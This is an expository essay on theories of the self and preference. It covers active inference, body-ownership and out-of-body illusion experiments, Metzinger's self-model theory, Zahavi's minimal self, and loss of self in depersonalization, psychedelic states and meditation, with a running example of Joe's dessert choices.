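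Suppose an animal's blood sugar falls below the level its brain predicts. The brain can revise its estimate, and the animal feels hungry. The brain can also make the body burn stored fat, which brings the sugar back up, or the animal can look for food. These last two responses reduce the prediction error by changing the signal to match the prediction, which theorists call active inference. They explain ordinary movement in the same way. On this account, a person raises an arm because the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and the muscles then make the prediction true.

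### Causes that last longer than a feeling

Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, extend this account from the body to character. A brain that predicts its own signals needs to represent their causes, and some of those causes are inside the organism. If you normally enjoy parties but have started leaving early, you may be becoming introverted, you may be depressed, or the parties may have got worse. To find out which, you might go to a party with different people.

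The result is a model with many levels. The lower levels contain causes that operate over seconds, such as those behind reaching for a cup. Higher levels contain plans that last weeks or months, and levels near the top contain traits such as fastidiousness. Each level helps predict the one below. Someone's daily desire for ice cream, for example, may be weaker in January because of a resolution to lose weight. One summer day without ice cream shouldn't change the model much, since it may be an accident, but a whole summer without it should.

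Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these lasting causes. They think Hume missed the self because he looked at too short a timescale, like someone who notices snow and falling leaves but denies that there are seasons. Nobody sees a season directly, but seasons are real and explain what people do see.

This self is more than a character in a story. It requires neither language nor seeing one's life as a story, so infants, animals and Strawson's Episodic people could all have one. People can also be wrong about this self, so Hohwy and Michael avoid Sebo's objection about Tim, the supposedly loving brother.

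Hohwy and Michael agree with Velleman, however, that what people believe about themselves can come true. In one of Gazzaniga's experiments, researchers told a split-brain patient to leave the room, giving the instruction only to her right hemisphere. When someone asked where she was going, her left hemisphere, which hadn't received the instruction, produced the answer that she was getting a soda, and she then got one. Hohwy and Michael think that children become who they are by a gentler version of this process. From early on, children imitate adults and interpret them as having goals and preferences. By 18 months, a child who watches an adult try and fail to close a drawer will tend to close it, copying what the adult meant to do. Adults in turn treat children as having characters, and children grow into those characters, so the self-model becomes one of the causes it represents.

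This makes a good case that a person has real traits and desires, but a weaker case that they amount to a self. Hume could accept all of them, since he compared the mind to a republic, which also has lasting institutions that explain its daily events. Hohwy and Michael reply that the levels of the self-model form an integrated whole because each predicts and corrects the others. That explains how the traits work together, but it doesn't add an owner who has them. Metzinger accepts much the same mechanisms and concludes that no self exists, so part of the disagreement is about what to call a self.

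This self also doesn't have to hold a unified set of preferences. It can contain both a desire for ice cream and a desire to lose weight, and which one the person acts on may change from month to month.

### Wanting as a kind of expecting

Active inference, unusually, treats wanting an outcome as expecting it. The agent has prior expectations about which outcomes it will experience and acts to bring them about, so a bad outcome is one that would surprise it.

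Suppose that Joe's prior expectations are 0.70 for cake, 0.25 for fruit and 0.05 for no dessert at all. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is 0.36 for cake, 1.39 for fruit and 3.00 for nothing. Fruit is always available, but the line for cake is long, and there is only a 50 percent chance that any will be left. The average surprise of waiting for cake is

0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.68

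which is more than 1.39, so Joe takes the fruit. If the chance of getting cake rises to 70 percent, the average falls to 1.15 and he joins the line.

This is the economists' standard theory of choice under risk in a different notation, with ln p in place of the value u of each prize. Fuller versions of active inference also favor plans that would reduce the agent's uncertainty. Joe might try an unfamiliar dessert partly to find out what it is like. Economists can explain this too, if he will later use what he learns, but in active inference curiosity and appetite are part of the same calculation. Active inference also fits cases like blood sugar, where a need is naturally described as a level that the body expects and works to maintain.

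But expecting something is usually different from wanting it. Someone on the way to the dentist may expect pain without wanting it, and a lottery player may want the jackpot without expecting to win. The theory can handle these cases only by separating two kinds of expectation. One kind predicts what will probably happen and should change with the evidence. The other describes the outcomes the agent acts to achieve, and must persist despite contrary evidence. A hungry animal that simply learned to expect low blood sugar would have no prediction error left to correct, and would starve. The second kind of expectation therefore has the same role in the theory that a preference had before.

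Writing preferences as probabilities also makes them consistent by definition, because probabilities are numbers and can always be ranked, with ties. The stamp collector's preferences would require p(A) > p(B) > p(C) > p(A), which is impossible. A modeler could still describe her by giving her different expectations depending on which stamp she has, but then she has no single ranking of the stamps. A modeler who gives Joe one fixed set of expectations is assuming that his preferences are consistent, and only his choices can show whether they are.

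### Whether anything could count against it

Critics have long asked why a creature that avoids surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual answer is that people expect food and company, so the room would soon become surprising. This is fair, but it shows how easily a theorist can choose the expectations to fit the behavior, since the theory could also explain people liking dark rooms if they did.

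The dispute about the rubber hand raises the same problem. If synchronous touch causes the illusion, the brain has inferred a single hand from sensory evidence. If suggestion causes it, the brain had a strong prior expectation. The general idea that the self is a prediction fits both explanations, so neither result tests it much.

Particular models are easier to test. Chancel and colleagues could have found that visual noise made no difference to the illusion, or that a fixed cutoff fitted better. However, they set each participant's prior probability of a single hand to whatever value best fitted the answers, rather than measuring it independently. That value averaged 0.80, although the taps were simultaneous on only one trial in seven. They acknowledge that it could partly reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted.

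They also asked the same 15 people to judge whether the taps were simultaneous, and tried to predict those judgments with the values they had fitted to the ownership judgments. The predictions were much better when they let the prior differ between the two tasks. When they fitted both sets of answers together, the prior was 0.83 for ownership and 0.65 for timing. This makes some sense, since a hand in the right place on the table is more likely to be yours than two taps are to be simultaneous. People with a high prior in one task also tended to have a high one in the other (a correlation of 0.71), so the prior seems to depend on both the question and something lasting about each person.

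Researchers could test preferences written as expectations in the same way. They could estimate Joe's expectations from what he eats in one cafeteria and use them, without adjustment, to predict what he will eat in another.

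## The full-body illusion and Metzinger's self-model theory

Someone who feels that a rubber hand is theirs still feels that they are sitting in their own chair and looking out through their own eyes. In an out-of-body experience, people seem to leave their body and look at it from somewhere else in the room. One night the Swiss biochemist Ernst Waelti found that he couldn't move in bed. He felt himself pull his hands out of his physical hands, as if out of stiff gloves, and then float headfirst into the air above the bed. Metzinger, who quotes his report, says that about 10 percent of the general population and 25 percent of students have had such an experience. In 2007, two research groups tried to produce something similar in healthy volunteers.

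### Watching one's own back

In *Video ergo sum* (2007), Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues, including Metzinger, placed a camera two meters behind each volunteer and sent the picture to a headset, so that volunteers saw their own backs in front of them. An experimenter stroked the volunteer's back for a minute, and the headset showed the strokes either as they happened or after a delay. In other trials, volunteers saw the back of a mannequin, or an object that didn't look like a body. After the stroking, the experimenters moved the blindfolded volunteers to another spot and asked them to return to where they had been standing.

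Volunteers often felt that the figure in front of them was their own body when the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, even if the figure was the mannequin. They also returned to a spot closer to the figure than after mismatched strokes. *Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies*, one of several successors to *Video ergo sum*, used two virtual bodies. People drifted toward them by an average of 11.7 cm when the strokes matched and 1.3 cm when they didn't, but a second study found no significant differences.

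Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, also used a headset to show people their own backs, filmed from two meters behind. But he touched their chests, which they couldn't see, with one plastic rod while moving another toward a point just below the cameras. In the headset, the second rod seemed to approach the chest of someone sitting where the cameras were. One of the 18 participants said, "I was sitting over there, behind myself." On a scale from −3 to +3, the participants gave an average rating of +2.1 to the statement that they were some distance behind the image of themselves. When the seen and felt touches alternated, the average was +0.5. It probably stayed above zero because the headset still showed the view from behind.

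Ehrsson tested 12 other people by swinging a hammer at the spot below the cameras, having told them that it would never hit them. Electrodes on their fingers recorded a stronger stress response if the seen and felt touches had coincided, and they rated their anxiety at 4.3 out of 10, compared with 2.6 when the touches had not coincided. To rule out the possibility that they had just learned to expect a touch whenever something moved toward the cameras, Ehrsson tested 11 more people and, for comparison, touched their real shoulder where they could see it in the headset. The seen and felt touches still coincided, but the hammer caused a weaker stress response.

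As with the rubber hand, people may partly feel what they think they are supposed to feel. Ehrsson included seven statements about other odd experiences as a check, and participants denied them, but he didn't measure which experiences they had expected.

The two groups of volunteers saw almost the same picture, yet the first shifted forward and the second backward. Lenggenhager, Mouthon and Blanke suggest that people feel they are wherever they see the touch (*Spatial aspects of bodily self-consciousness*, 2009). To compare the two methods, they had 21 men lie face down on a table and watch their own bodies through a camera two meters above. Each man held a ball and imagined dropping it, pressing a button when he imagined letting go and again when he imagined it hitting the floor. The lower he felt he was, the sooner the imaginary ball should land.

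With matching strokes on the back, the fall averaged 736 milliseconds, against 833 for mismatched strokes, so the men seem to have felt closer to the body they saw below them. A real ball would take about 450 milliseconds to fall from the table, so only the differences mean much. Matching strokes on the chest should have made the men feel higher, closer to the camera, and lengthened the fall. But it averaged 792 milliseconds, slightly less than the 820 for mismatched strokes, and that difference could easily be chance. Lenggenhager and her colleagues infer an upward shift because the fall took longer than it did with matching strokes on the back, but the men may have felt lower when their backs were stroked.

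None of this amounts to an experience like Waelti's. A drift of 12 cm is far less than floating to the ceiling, and Ehrsson's participants firmly denied floating out of their bodies, with an average rating of −2.1. Metzinger concedes that the experiment he worked on reproduced only some aspects of an out-of-body experience, because volunteers didn't feel that they had left their body. He suspects that a full one also requires a conflict between vision and the sense of balance. Ehrsson's looser definition requires only that an awake person sees their body from outside it. He leaves open whether his illusion has the same cause as the experiences of neurological patients.

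### Which body, where, and from what viewpoint

These experiments separate three things that normally go together. Ownership is the feeling that a body or a limb is one's own. Self-location is the place where one feels located. The first-person perspective, in its simplest sense, is the point from which one sees the world.

The rubber hand illusion changes people's sense of owning a hand, but not their sense of where they are. In the full-body illusion, stroking the back changes their sense of owning a whole body and shifts their self-location toward that body. Stroking the chest shifts self-location to the cameras and makes people more inclined to feel that they are looking at someone else. The strokes don't change the viewpoint in either version, because the headset fixes it. Lenggenhager and colleagues note that body ownership, self-location and viewpoint can also separate in neurological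 patients. Some feel that they are in their body but see from somewhere else. Others switch rapidly between two viewpoints and can't tell which is theirs.

It is less certain that people really feel they own a body they see from behind. *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body* describes a disagreement among researchers about whether this is possible. People recognize themselves in a mirror without feeling that they are behind the glass, and some volunteers who reported ownership may have meant only that they recognized themselves in this way. A feeling of ownership is more plausible in *If I Were You*, where participants looked down and saw a mannequin's body in place of their own, through cameras mounted at its eyes.

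### A model that does not look like a model

Metzinger sees the illusions as examples of how the brain can change its model of the person it belongs to. His theory starts from the idea that a brain state represents whatever it stands in for, as a pattern of activity might stand in for the book you are holding. He calls the state a simulation if it stands in for something merely possible, such as tomorrow's lunch.

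A system can also represent itself. One of Metzinger's examples is a four-legged robot that Bongard and his colleagues built without programming in its shape. The robot makes a random movement, records its sensor readings, and generates 15 models of its own body that might explain them. It then makes the movement for which the models' predictions differ most and uses the result to improve the models. When they converge, it uses the best one to work out how to walk. After the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and learned to limp. The robot has a self-model, and it doesn't need to be conscious to have one.

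People have self-models too, and Metzinger calls the conscious part the phenomenal self-model. It contains whatever someone can currently notice about themselves, including bodily sensations, moods and thoughts. It can be wrong. A man called Philip had lost his left arm but still felt it, and for years it had felt frozen in place. The neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran had him put his right arm in a box with a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where his left arm would have been. When Philip tried to move both arms, he felt the missing one move. When he closed his eyes, it froze again. The visual information from the mirror had changed his self-model.

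The self-model always receives some input, because signals from inside the body keep arriving even in a dark, silent room. Metzinger thinks this constant input gives experience a stable center.

But Bongard's robot also has a model of itself, and presumably it doesn't feel that it is someone. Metzinger explains the difference by transparency. A transparent representation is one that its user can't recognize as a representation. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) defines it more exactly as a representation whose earlier stages of processing are unavailable to attention. When you look at a book, for example, no amount of staring will reveal the brain activity that lets you see it. Metzinger suggests that the brain builds these representations too fast for its slower monitoring processes to detect. There was also no evolutionary pressure to make them noticeable,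 since our ancestors needed to know that a wolf was nearby, not that their brains were representing one.

The opposite of transparent is opaque, and there are degrees in between. Thoughts are usually opaque, because people know that what they are thinking may be false. Bodily sensations are usually transparent. Emotions can switch between the two. While you trust a friend, the friend's reliability seems like a fact, but if the friend lets you down, you start to see your trust as a judgment that turned out to be wrong.

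In a lucid dream, the dreamer realizes that she is dreaming, so almost everything around her becomes opaque. Yet she still seems real to herself. She thinks she is having a dream, not that she is a character in one. Metzinger predicts that if her whole self-model also became opaque, she would stop feeling that she is a self. Believing his theory is not enough to cause this, just as knowing that a hand is rubber is not enough to stop people from feeling that it is theirs. The prediction is hard to test, because anyone who reports having had no self must rely on a memory of something that happened to them. Metzinger admits that such a report seems to contradict itself.

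People are often aware of themselves looking at a book, as well as of the book. Metzinger calls this awareness the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation, "intentionality" being the philosophical term for the way a mental state can be about something. The model's content is something like "I am someone who is now looking at this book" or "I am someone who is now deciding to get more juice". A conscious system with such a model represents itself as perceiving and acting. If it can't recognize the model as a model, it will take itself to be someone who perceives and acts. This is Metzinger's notion of a first-person perspective, and it involves much more than having a viewpoint.

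### Whether anyone has a self

Metzinger concludes that there are no selves, and that nobody has ever been or had one. This doesn't follow just from the claim that the brain represents a self, because some things that brains represent exist and others don't. Metzinger describes a woman, AZ, who was born without forearms or legs but has always felt phantom ones. Her self-model includes legs, as most people's do, so only examining the body can show whether the legs in a self-model exist.

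Metzinger also argues that his theory explains why people feel like selves without assuming that selves exist. If that feeling was the only reason to believe in an inner self, no reason remains. This is a good argument against adding an unexplained ingredient to the brain, but removing a reason to believe in a self is weaker than giving evidence that there isn't one.

The other argument is that nothing in an organism matches the self that people experience. In Metzinger's account, people experience themselves as having an unchanging core, as indivisible, and as able in principle to exist on their own. The conscious self-model doesn't fit this description, since it is a process that stops in deep sleep and starts again in the morning.

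An obvious objection is that "I" could refer to the organism, which lasts for decades, has experiences and does things. Its self-model is also often accurate. If you feel that you are sitting down, you probably are. Metzinger agrees that organisms exist, but says that "an organism is not a self".

The strength of Metzinger's case against the self depends on how wrong people can be about something before they should stop believing in it. People once thought that whales were fish, and when they learned otherwise they didn't conclude that there were no whales. But when people stopped believing that certain women had magical powers, they concluded that there were no witches, even though the women were real. If a self has to be an unchanging, indivisible core, then selves, like witches, don't exist. If it only has to be a lasting owner of experiences and author of actions, it could be the person,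 whose existence Metzinger's theory gives no reason to deny.

*The Problem With Metzinger* objects that Metzinger's theory leaves us with a world made up of processes and events. Metzinger does say that we are processes rather than things, but a process can still be real, as a hurricane is.

Calling the self an illusion implies that somebody is having the illusion. *Précis* describes people as systems that constantly confuse themselves with the content of their self-model. Three years later, Metzinger rejects this sort of description as a logical error, because a bodily self-model is not a belief, and at that level there is nobody in the brain who could be confused. This seems right, but an adult who believes that she has an unchanging core does have a belief, and it can be false.

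### Zahavi's minimal self

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi thinks Metzinger has overlooked a much simpler self. In *The experiential self*, Zahavi (2011) defends an idea widespread in phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies experience as it appears to the person having it. Suppose you and a friend eat the same cake. Your experience of its taste is present to you in a way that your friend's is not. Zahavi holds that every experience has this first-person character, even when the person isn't thinking about themselves, and that this character is the minimal self. On this view, a self-model can't explain the minimal self, because a conscious model would itself have to be present to someone.

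In Metzinger's theory, the brain adds the sense that something is "mine" and can leave it out. Some people with schizophrenia have thoughts that don't seem to be theirs, and some people with brain damage deny that their own leg belongs to them. He explains these cases as failures to build the thought or the leg into the self-model. He also believes that in certain mystical states and in severe depersonalization, people have experiences without any sense of self.

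The patients are not good counterexamples to Zahavi. A woman who complains about an alien thought is still aware of it herself, since she couldn't complain about a thought that only somebody else was aware of. Experiences without any sense of self would be better counterexamples, if people report them accurately. Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*, uses psychedelic experiences to argue that Zahavi's side faces a dilemma. If the first-person character of experience is something people can notice, some experiences lack it. If Zahavi's side defines it so that no experience could lack it, they have conceded that people can be conscious without being conscious of themselves.

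In *Being You — Or Not*, Zahavi (2024) also asks whether people who deny that selves exist, or who treat the experienced world as a product of the brain, can still talk meaningfully about "you" and "we". Seth is one of his targets. Metzinger, who often writes "we", could reply that he is talking about organisms. That reply works, but it makes it seem even more likely that "I" refers to the organism.

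Even if Zahavi is right, his minimal self doesn't determine what anyone prefers. Joe wants cake at noon and fruit at three, and both desires are present to him in the same way. The fact that each experience is present to someone also doesn't by itself show that it is the same someone from noon to three.

### Wants that feel like one's own

Metzinger says little about preferences, but his theory covers goals. When someone decides to do something, their model of the intentionality relation has a goal as its object, such as the completed action. As Joe reaches for the cake, his brain may represent him as about to have it.

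Metzinger thinks the point of a self-model is control. When macaques learn to pull food toward themselves with a rake, their brains begin to treat the tip of the rake like part of the hand. Other monkeys learned to operate a robot arm with signals recorded from their brains, and eventually stopped moving their own arms while doing so. In both cases, the brain seems to have started controlling the tool as part of the body.

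Desires may work similarly. If Joe's brain includes his desire for cake in his self-model, he can think about it, plan around it or resist it. A goal can also guide behavior without seeming to be one's own. People with delusions of control, for example, carry out ordinary actions but feel as though someone else had willed them.

Transparency would explain why Joe is so sure that he really wanted the fruit. A transparent desire just seems to be there, not like something his brain has represented, perhaps wrongly, so he sees no need to check it against what he usually eats. Desires can also become opaque. Someone who has given up smoking may learn to regard the urge for a cigarette as only a craving, which no longer seems to show what she really wants, even if it is as strong as ever.

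People can also become aware of their own wanting. If Joe notices himself reaching for the cake, he now has a second model, of himself wanting cake. According to Metzinger, this awareness can let people stop an action they have begun, or want to want something else. In later work, he uses the term "mental autonomy" for the ability to control one's own mental processes, particularly by stopping them. He argues that people lose this ability whenever their minds wander, because they usually don't notice it happening and so can't decide to stop. If Joe takes the cake while daydreaming, he hasn't considered the fruit, let alone found that he prefers the cake.

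Mental autonomy doesn't require a consistent ranking, however. On Monday, Joe might stop himself from taking the cake because he wants to be healthier. On Tuesday, he might stop himself from taking the fruit because he wants to be less strict with himself. He is in control on both days, and both decisions feel like his own, but he has reversed his ranking of cake and fruit.

The stamp collector could likewise approve of each of her three swaps as she makes it and still lose money. If she thinks about all three preferences together, she may notice that they form a circle and change one. A self-model that includes her past and future choices makes this easier. It lets her create a consistent ranking, which is different from finding one that already existed.

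## Losing the sense of self in meditation, psychedelic states and depersonalization

If a self-model helps people keep their preferences in order, people who lose the sense of being a self should find it harder to want things and to choose between them. Many people report losing this sense, some after taking a psychedelic drug, some through meditation, and others during a period of stress, when they hadn't sought the experience and wanted it to stop.

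### Detachment and ego dissolution

Depersonalization is a feeling of detachment from one's own thoughts, emotions or body. One sufferer noticed their hands and feet moving "as if they did not belong to me". It often comes with derealization, in which the surroundings seem foggy or unreal. Pons, Galante and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self*, estimate that 1 to 2 percent of people have the disorder. The paper quotes another sufferer, who said that music, which usually moved them, "might as well be someone mincing potatoes". This person seems to have lost the pleasure of music along with the sense of self, and probably a reason to listen to it.

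Advanced meditators describe similar states much more positively. One told an interviewer about a conversation in which "it felt like I wasn't doing the talking", and another described a calm that spread over everything. Many Buddhist traditions regard such a state as an insight.

People who take psychedelics sometimes report ego dissolution, in which the sense of self fades and the boundary between self and world seems to disappear. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* gives typical descriptions, such as "I lost all sense of ego" and "I felt at one with the universe". High doses make ego dissolution more likely. Millière's *Looking for the Self* (2017) reviews questionnaire evidence that three classes of drug can cause it: psychedelics such as LSD, anesthetics such as ketamine, and drugs that activate the brain's kappa opioid receptors. These drugs act on different receptors,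 so there may be several ways to produce the same experience, or the questionnaires may not be distinguishing between different experiences.

Researchers often measure ego dissolution with the Ego-Dissolution Inventory, on which people rate eight statements from 0 to 100. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* objects that such studies leave "self" undefined. According to *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, people who report losing their sense of self may mean that they stopped thinking about themselves, no longer felt separate from the world, lost the sense of having a body, or lost touch with their life story. K.C. had lost much of his life story, but this would not normally be called ego dissolution.

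### Pleasant and unpleasant detachment

Pons and colleagues compared 60 people whose detachment had started with meditation and 61 whose detachment had other triggers, most often stress or anxiety. They left out anyone who had felt detached only while under the influence of a drug. Participants filled in questionnaires during a video call. On the main one, the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, they rated how often they had each of 29 experiences, such as feeling as if they were moving like a robot, and how long each lasted.

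The meditators scored 92.8 on average and the others 108.5. Both averages are well above 70, the usual cutoff for the disorder, although only four of the 121 participants had a diagnosis. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, their experiences may still have differed in strength.

The meditators rated their experiences as more pleasant than the others did, averaging 4.4 versus 3.0 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant). But people could choose several ratings, and 77 percent of the meditators chose at least one on the unpleasant side. The meditators also reported less fear, grief and similar distress overall, but this difference was not significant among people who scored above the cutoff. These results suggest that strong detachment can be upsetting even when meditation causes it.

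The groups already differed in that the non-meditators were much more likely to have a current mental disorder (43 percent compared with 12 percent), and stress and trauma are painful with or without depersonalization. Eight of the meditators filled in a second set of questionnaires about an episode with another cause. Their depersonalization scores for the two episodes didn't differ significantly, but their distress scores did. Eight people are too few to settle much, but their answers suggest that the circumstances, or how people interpret the experience, affect how bad it feels.

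Of 44 meditators who answered questions about timing, 25 said that at least one change was permanent. The most common permanent changes were that their thoughts seemed to have a life of their own, and that they felt detached from their memories, as if they hadn't been involved in the events. Strawson describes a similar detachment from his memory of falling out of a boat, and he considers it perfectly normal.

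### A useful fiction

*Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, "Self unbound"* discusses an explanation of ego dissolution that the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans proposed in 2017. Their explanation starts from how people see objects. When a red ball rolls past, the brain has to work out that the redness, the roundness and the movement belong to one thing. It does this by predicting a single object with all three, and correcting the prediction if it fails.

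Letheby and Gerrans think the self-model groups together whatever matters to the organism. An empty stomach, a deadline and a friend's frown are linked because they all seem to matter to a single self, which the model represents as indivisible and the same from year to year. Like Metzinger, they conclude that there is no self, because nothing in the organism fits that description. The model is still useful, and they compare it to an "existential placebo".

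On their account, psychedelics disrupt this model but not the system that marks things as important. Things then seem deeply significant, but unrelated to the person's goals. If Joe took LSD before lunch, he might find the cake magnificent without wanting to eat it. The theory therefore implies that people should want things less while the drug is active, even if nothing seems dull to them.

Hohwy and John Michael defend the view that the self-model refers to something real, and Michael asks why the model must represent an indivisible self. People process information about themselves faster than other information, but they also give some priority to information about friends and family, and even to an arbitrary shape that an experimenter has paired with the word "you". These gradations would be surprising if the self-model represented one thing with a sharp boundary. Michael also suggests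 that the model could refer to the real causes of someone's behavior but misrepresent them.

Another contributor, Inês Hipólito, asks how a self that doesn't exist could organize anything. Letheby and Gerrans can answer that the brain's model of a self does the organizing, and that model exists. Similarly, a child may go to bed early on Christmas Eve because she believes in Santa Claus, even though he doesn't exist.

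### Feelings that seem to belong to nobody

In depersonalization, by contrast, things often stop seeming to matter. Gerrans (2020), in *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience*, explains this by dividing the self-model into several layers. One represents the living body, and another represents the main character of a life story. A layer between them represents what he calls "affective me", whose feelings rise and fall as its goals succeed or fail. He thinks depersonalization disrupts this middle layer but leaves the body and the story in place.

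His main example is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain in their body but say it doesn't seem to be theirs. The brain registers the damage and predicts distress. But the anterior insula, a region that helps turn bodily signals into emotions, is underactive, so the person doesn't feel the predicted distress. This prediction error persists, and the person feels as if the pain were not happening to her.

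Gerrans's theory closely links the sense that a feeling is one's own to the feeling's power to motivate. If he is right, the missing self need not be the reason depersonalized people lose interest in things, because the underactive insula could cause both.

### Wanting without control

Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, connect the self with control instead. They describe the self-model as the brain's estimate of what the organism wants and what it can do. Someone who sends an email expects to see it leave the screen, and expects the recipient to know what it said when they next meet. From many such expectations, the brain learns how much it can control, in the next second and over much longer periods. Deane and colleagues suggest that in depersonalization the brain infers that it has lost this control. *Consciousness in active inference* adds that the loss extends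 to every part of life, which is why the world looks flat and people no longer feel drawn to do anything in it.

Joe's lunch shows how this could stop someone from choosing without changing his preferences. In the earlier example, his surprise was 0.36 at getting cake, 1.39 at getting fruit and 3.00 at getting no dessert. If Joe can rely on his actions to work, reaching for the cake is clearly best. But suppose he comes to expect that all three outcomes are equally likely whatever he does. Every action then has the same average surprise:

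(0.36 + 1.39 + 3.00) / 3 = 1.58

He still ranks cake above fruit, but he has no reason to reach for either. Anyone who watched only his choices might conclude that he had no preference.

According to *Consciousness in active inference*, meditators feel that they have gained control, which would help to explain why they often enjoy losing the sense of self. In *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, Prest and Berryman (2026) instead propose that as meditators let go of clinging and aversion, the brain assigns less precision to beliefs at the higher levels of its model, and inference moves to lower and lower levels. In Hohwy and Michael's version of that model, traits and long-term plans are near the top, so a resolution to eat less ice cream should have less influence on a deep meditator, although the craving might fade as well.

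### Byrnes's Active Self

In a 2024 series of blog posts, the physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain why people feel that they cause their own decisions. Like the predictive theorists, he assumes that the brain learns by predicting whatever it encounters, including living things. *Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE*, one of the posts, gives the example of a woman drinking coffee. Nobody could predict exactly how she will move her arm, but the coffee will almost certainly end up in her mouth. Observers treat this unpredictability as a property of the woman herself, a sort of inner spark, and say that she "wants" the coffee.

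The brain also has to predict its own activity. Thoughts come up that it didn't foresee, yet they tend to lead to particular results. It explains them the way it explains the coffee drinker, by assuming that something inside wants those results and makes the decisions. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. People intuitively imagine that nothing causes the Active Self to want what it wants. That is why it can be unsettling to learn that a hormone from an empty stomach makes people hungry, since it may then seem that they didn't really want lunch.

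Byrnes thinks that nothing in the brain corresponds to the Active Self, an uncaused decider, whereas Letheby and Gerrans deny that there is an indivisible thing that has experiences. In a later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes adds that the better someone can predict a person, the less sense the idea of an uncaused decider makes. The idea of preferences still makes sense, because knowing that Joe likes cake helps someone predict what he will do.

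*Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, the last post in the series, explains why some wants seem to be "my desires" and others only urges. According to Byrnes, an attractive thought sets off planning to make it come true. A woman who is trying to quit smoking may find the thought of a cigarette attractive but the thought of herself smoking it unpleasant. She will then describe the wish to smoke as an urge that gets in her way, and the wish to quit as what she really wants. Byrnes thinks both come from her brain in much the same way.

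Joe's remark about the fruit may have a similar explanation. Perhaps he likes to think of himself as someone who eats fruit, while the cake simply looks delicious. If so, "I really wanted the fruit" describes fairly accurately how he likes to see himself, but it is a poor guide to what he will take tomorrow.

The distinction between desires and urges also affects what people do. Suppose the woman considers driving to a friend's house so that the smell of smoke there will break her resolve. To plan this, she has to picture herself giving in, which is unpleasant, so she drops the idea. She might still get a cigarette through a quicker plan that doesn't make her think about herself. Byrnes concludes that people plan most carefully for the things they like to think of themselves as wanting.

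Byrnes explains willpower in a similar way. Someone who forces himself out of bed keeps his attention on the thought of getting up, so that the softness of the pillow can't distract him. This often fails, and Byrnes suggests that it fails because holding one's attention in place is itself unpleasant. The person may switch between planning to get up and finding excuses to stay in bed until he settles on one. This account doesn't require his wants to form a single ranking.

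### Lightning without Jupiter

If the Active Self is a learned concept, a person could have several such concepts, or none. Byrnes thinks people with dissociative identity disorder have several and some meditators have none. His evidence about the meditators comes mainly from interviews by Jeffery Martin, who uses the term "persistent non-symbolic experience" for what others call awakening or enlightenment. Some of Martin's interviewees said they had no sense of agency and couldn't make decisions. They felt that life was unfolding while they watched.

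Such people included a doctoral student, a young professor building a strong career, and an executive who served on several boards. Byrnes compares the mistake of expecting them to stay in bed all day to one that Julius Caesar might make. If a time traveler told Caesar that Jupiter doesn't cause lightning, Caesar would think she meant that there was no lightning.

Byrnes therefore argues that people's models of themselves have less to do with their motivation than one would suppose. He compares switching between personalities to ordinary changes of mood, and thinks people obey a hypnotist for much the same reasons they follow instructions from anyone they admire and trust. He also notes that people who say they are one with a universal consciousness still want others to like them as ordinary human beings, not as the universe.

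Byrnes does think self-models affect motivation in one way, through associations between thoughts. The idea of driving to the beach is attractive until it reminds you of the traffic. Losing the Active Self changes which thoughts bring up which others. Suppose a friend emails to say she has news about her health. You feel anxious, and noticing this makes you expect to feel worse, which keeps the anxiety going. Byrnes suggests that without an Active Self to connect awareness with the body, noticing the anxiety no longer sustains it.

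This can make life more pleasant, but a person who never worries may put off seeing a doctor. Martin's interviewees sometimes forgot appointments, which Byrnes attributes to their thinking less about themselves and what they are supposed to do that day. A patient with dissociative identity disorder might make a promise as one personality and forget it as another.

These effects seem too large to fit Byrnes's claim. They could change whether someone sees a doctor or keeps a promise. By his own account, people choose which plans to pursue partly by how they feel about the thought of themselves carrying them out. If losing the Active Self changes that feeling, it should change their goals too. *Meditation insights as phase shifts in your self-model* argues that meditation also changes where people feel the boundary between themselves and the world, which might affect how much they want things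 for others. The interviews better support a narrower conclusion, that people can work toward demanding goals without feeling that they are the ones doing it.

Even that depends on weak evidence. *The PNSE Paper* (2019) explains that Martin looked for people who considered themselves enlightened and belonged to a community that accepted the claim. He says he found 1,200. Anyone who had lost all drive would be less likely to have a career, and perhaps less likely to volunteer for the study. The professor's success also doesn't show that she wants it as much as she used to. Byrnes treats the interviews as a collection of anecdotes, and says he has meditated for only a few hours in his life.

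### Whether to believe the reports

Martin and Pons both relied on what people said about themselves, often long after the experience began, and such reports can be wrong. Some of Martin's interviewees thought they had become worse at remembering their own lives, but he saw no sign of a real problem. They might also be wrong that they have no ability to make decisions.

Meditators also learn what to look for. Daniel Ingram, a meditation teacher whom Byrnes quotes, tells students to notice that sensations and even intentions "arise on their own". In Metzinger's terms, this practice might make intentions opaque, or it might just teach people to describe them differently. Martin found that many interviewees were certain their own version of the experience was the true one, and doubted that people who described it differently had experienced it at all.

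However, training can't explain everything. In the survey by Pons and colleagues, 22 of the meditators had their first episode within 100 hours of practice. Half of the comparison group had meditated for five hours or less in their lives, and they reported much the same detachment. A teacher's instruction may have more influence on whether people welcome the experience than on whether they have it. Pons and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't ask whether participants practiced within a tradition such as Buddhism.

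Distinguishing the self from the person mostly resolves the contradiction that Metzinger sees in reports of having had no self. A person can remember an hour in which she had no sense of being a self, just as she can remember an hour in which she felt no pain. But her memory is evidence only of how that hour felt. She would give the same report if she had an inner self that she had stopped noticing.

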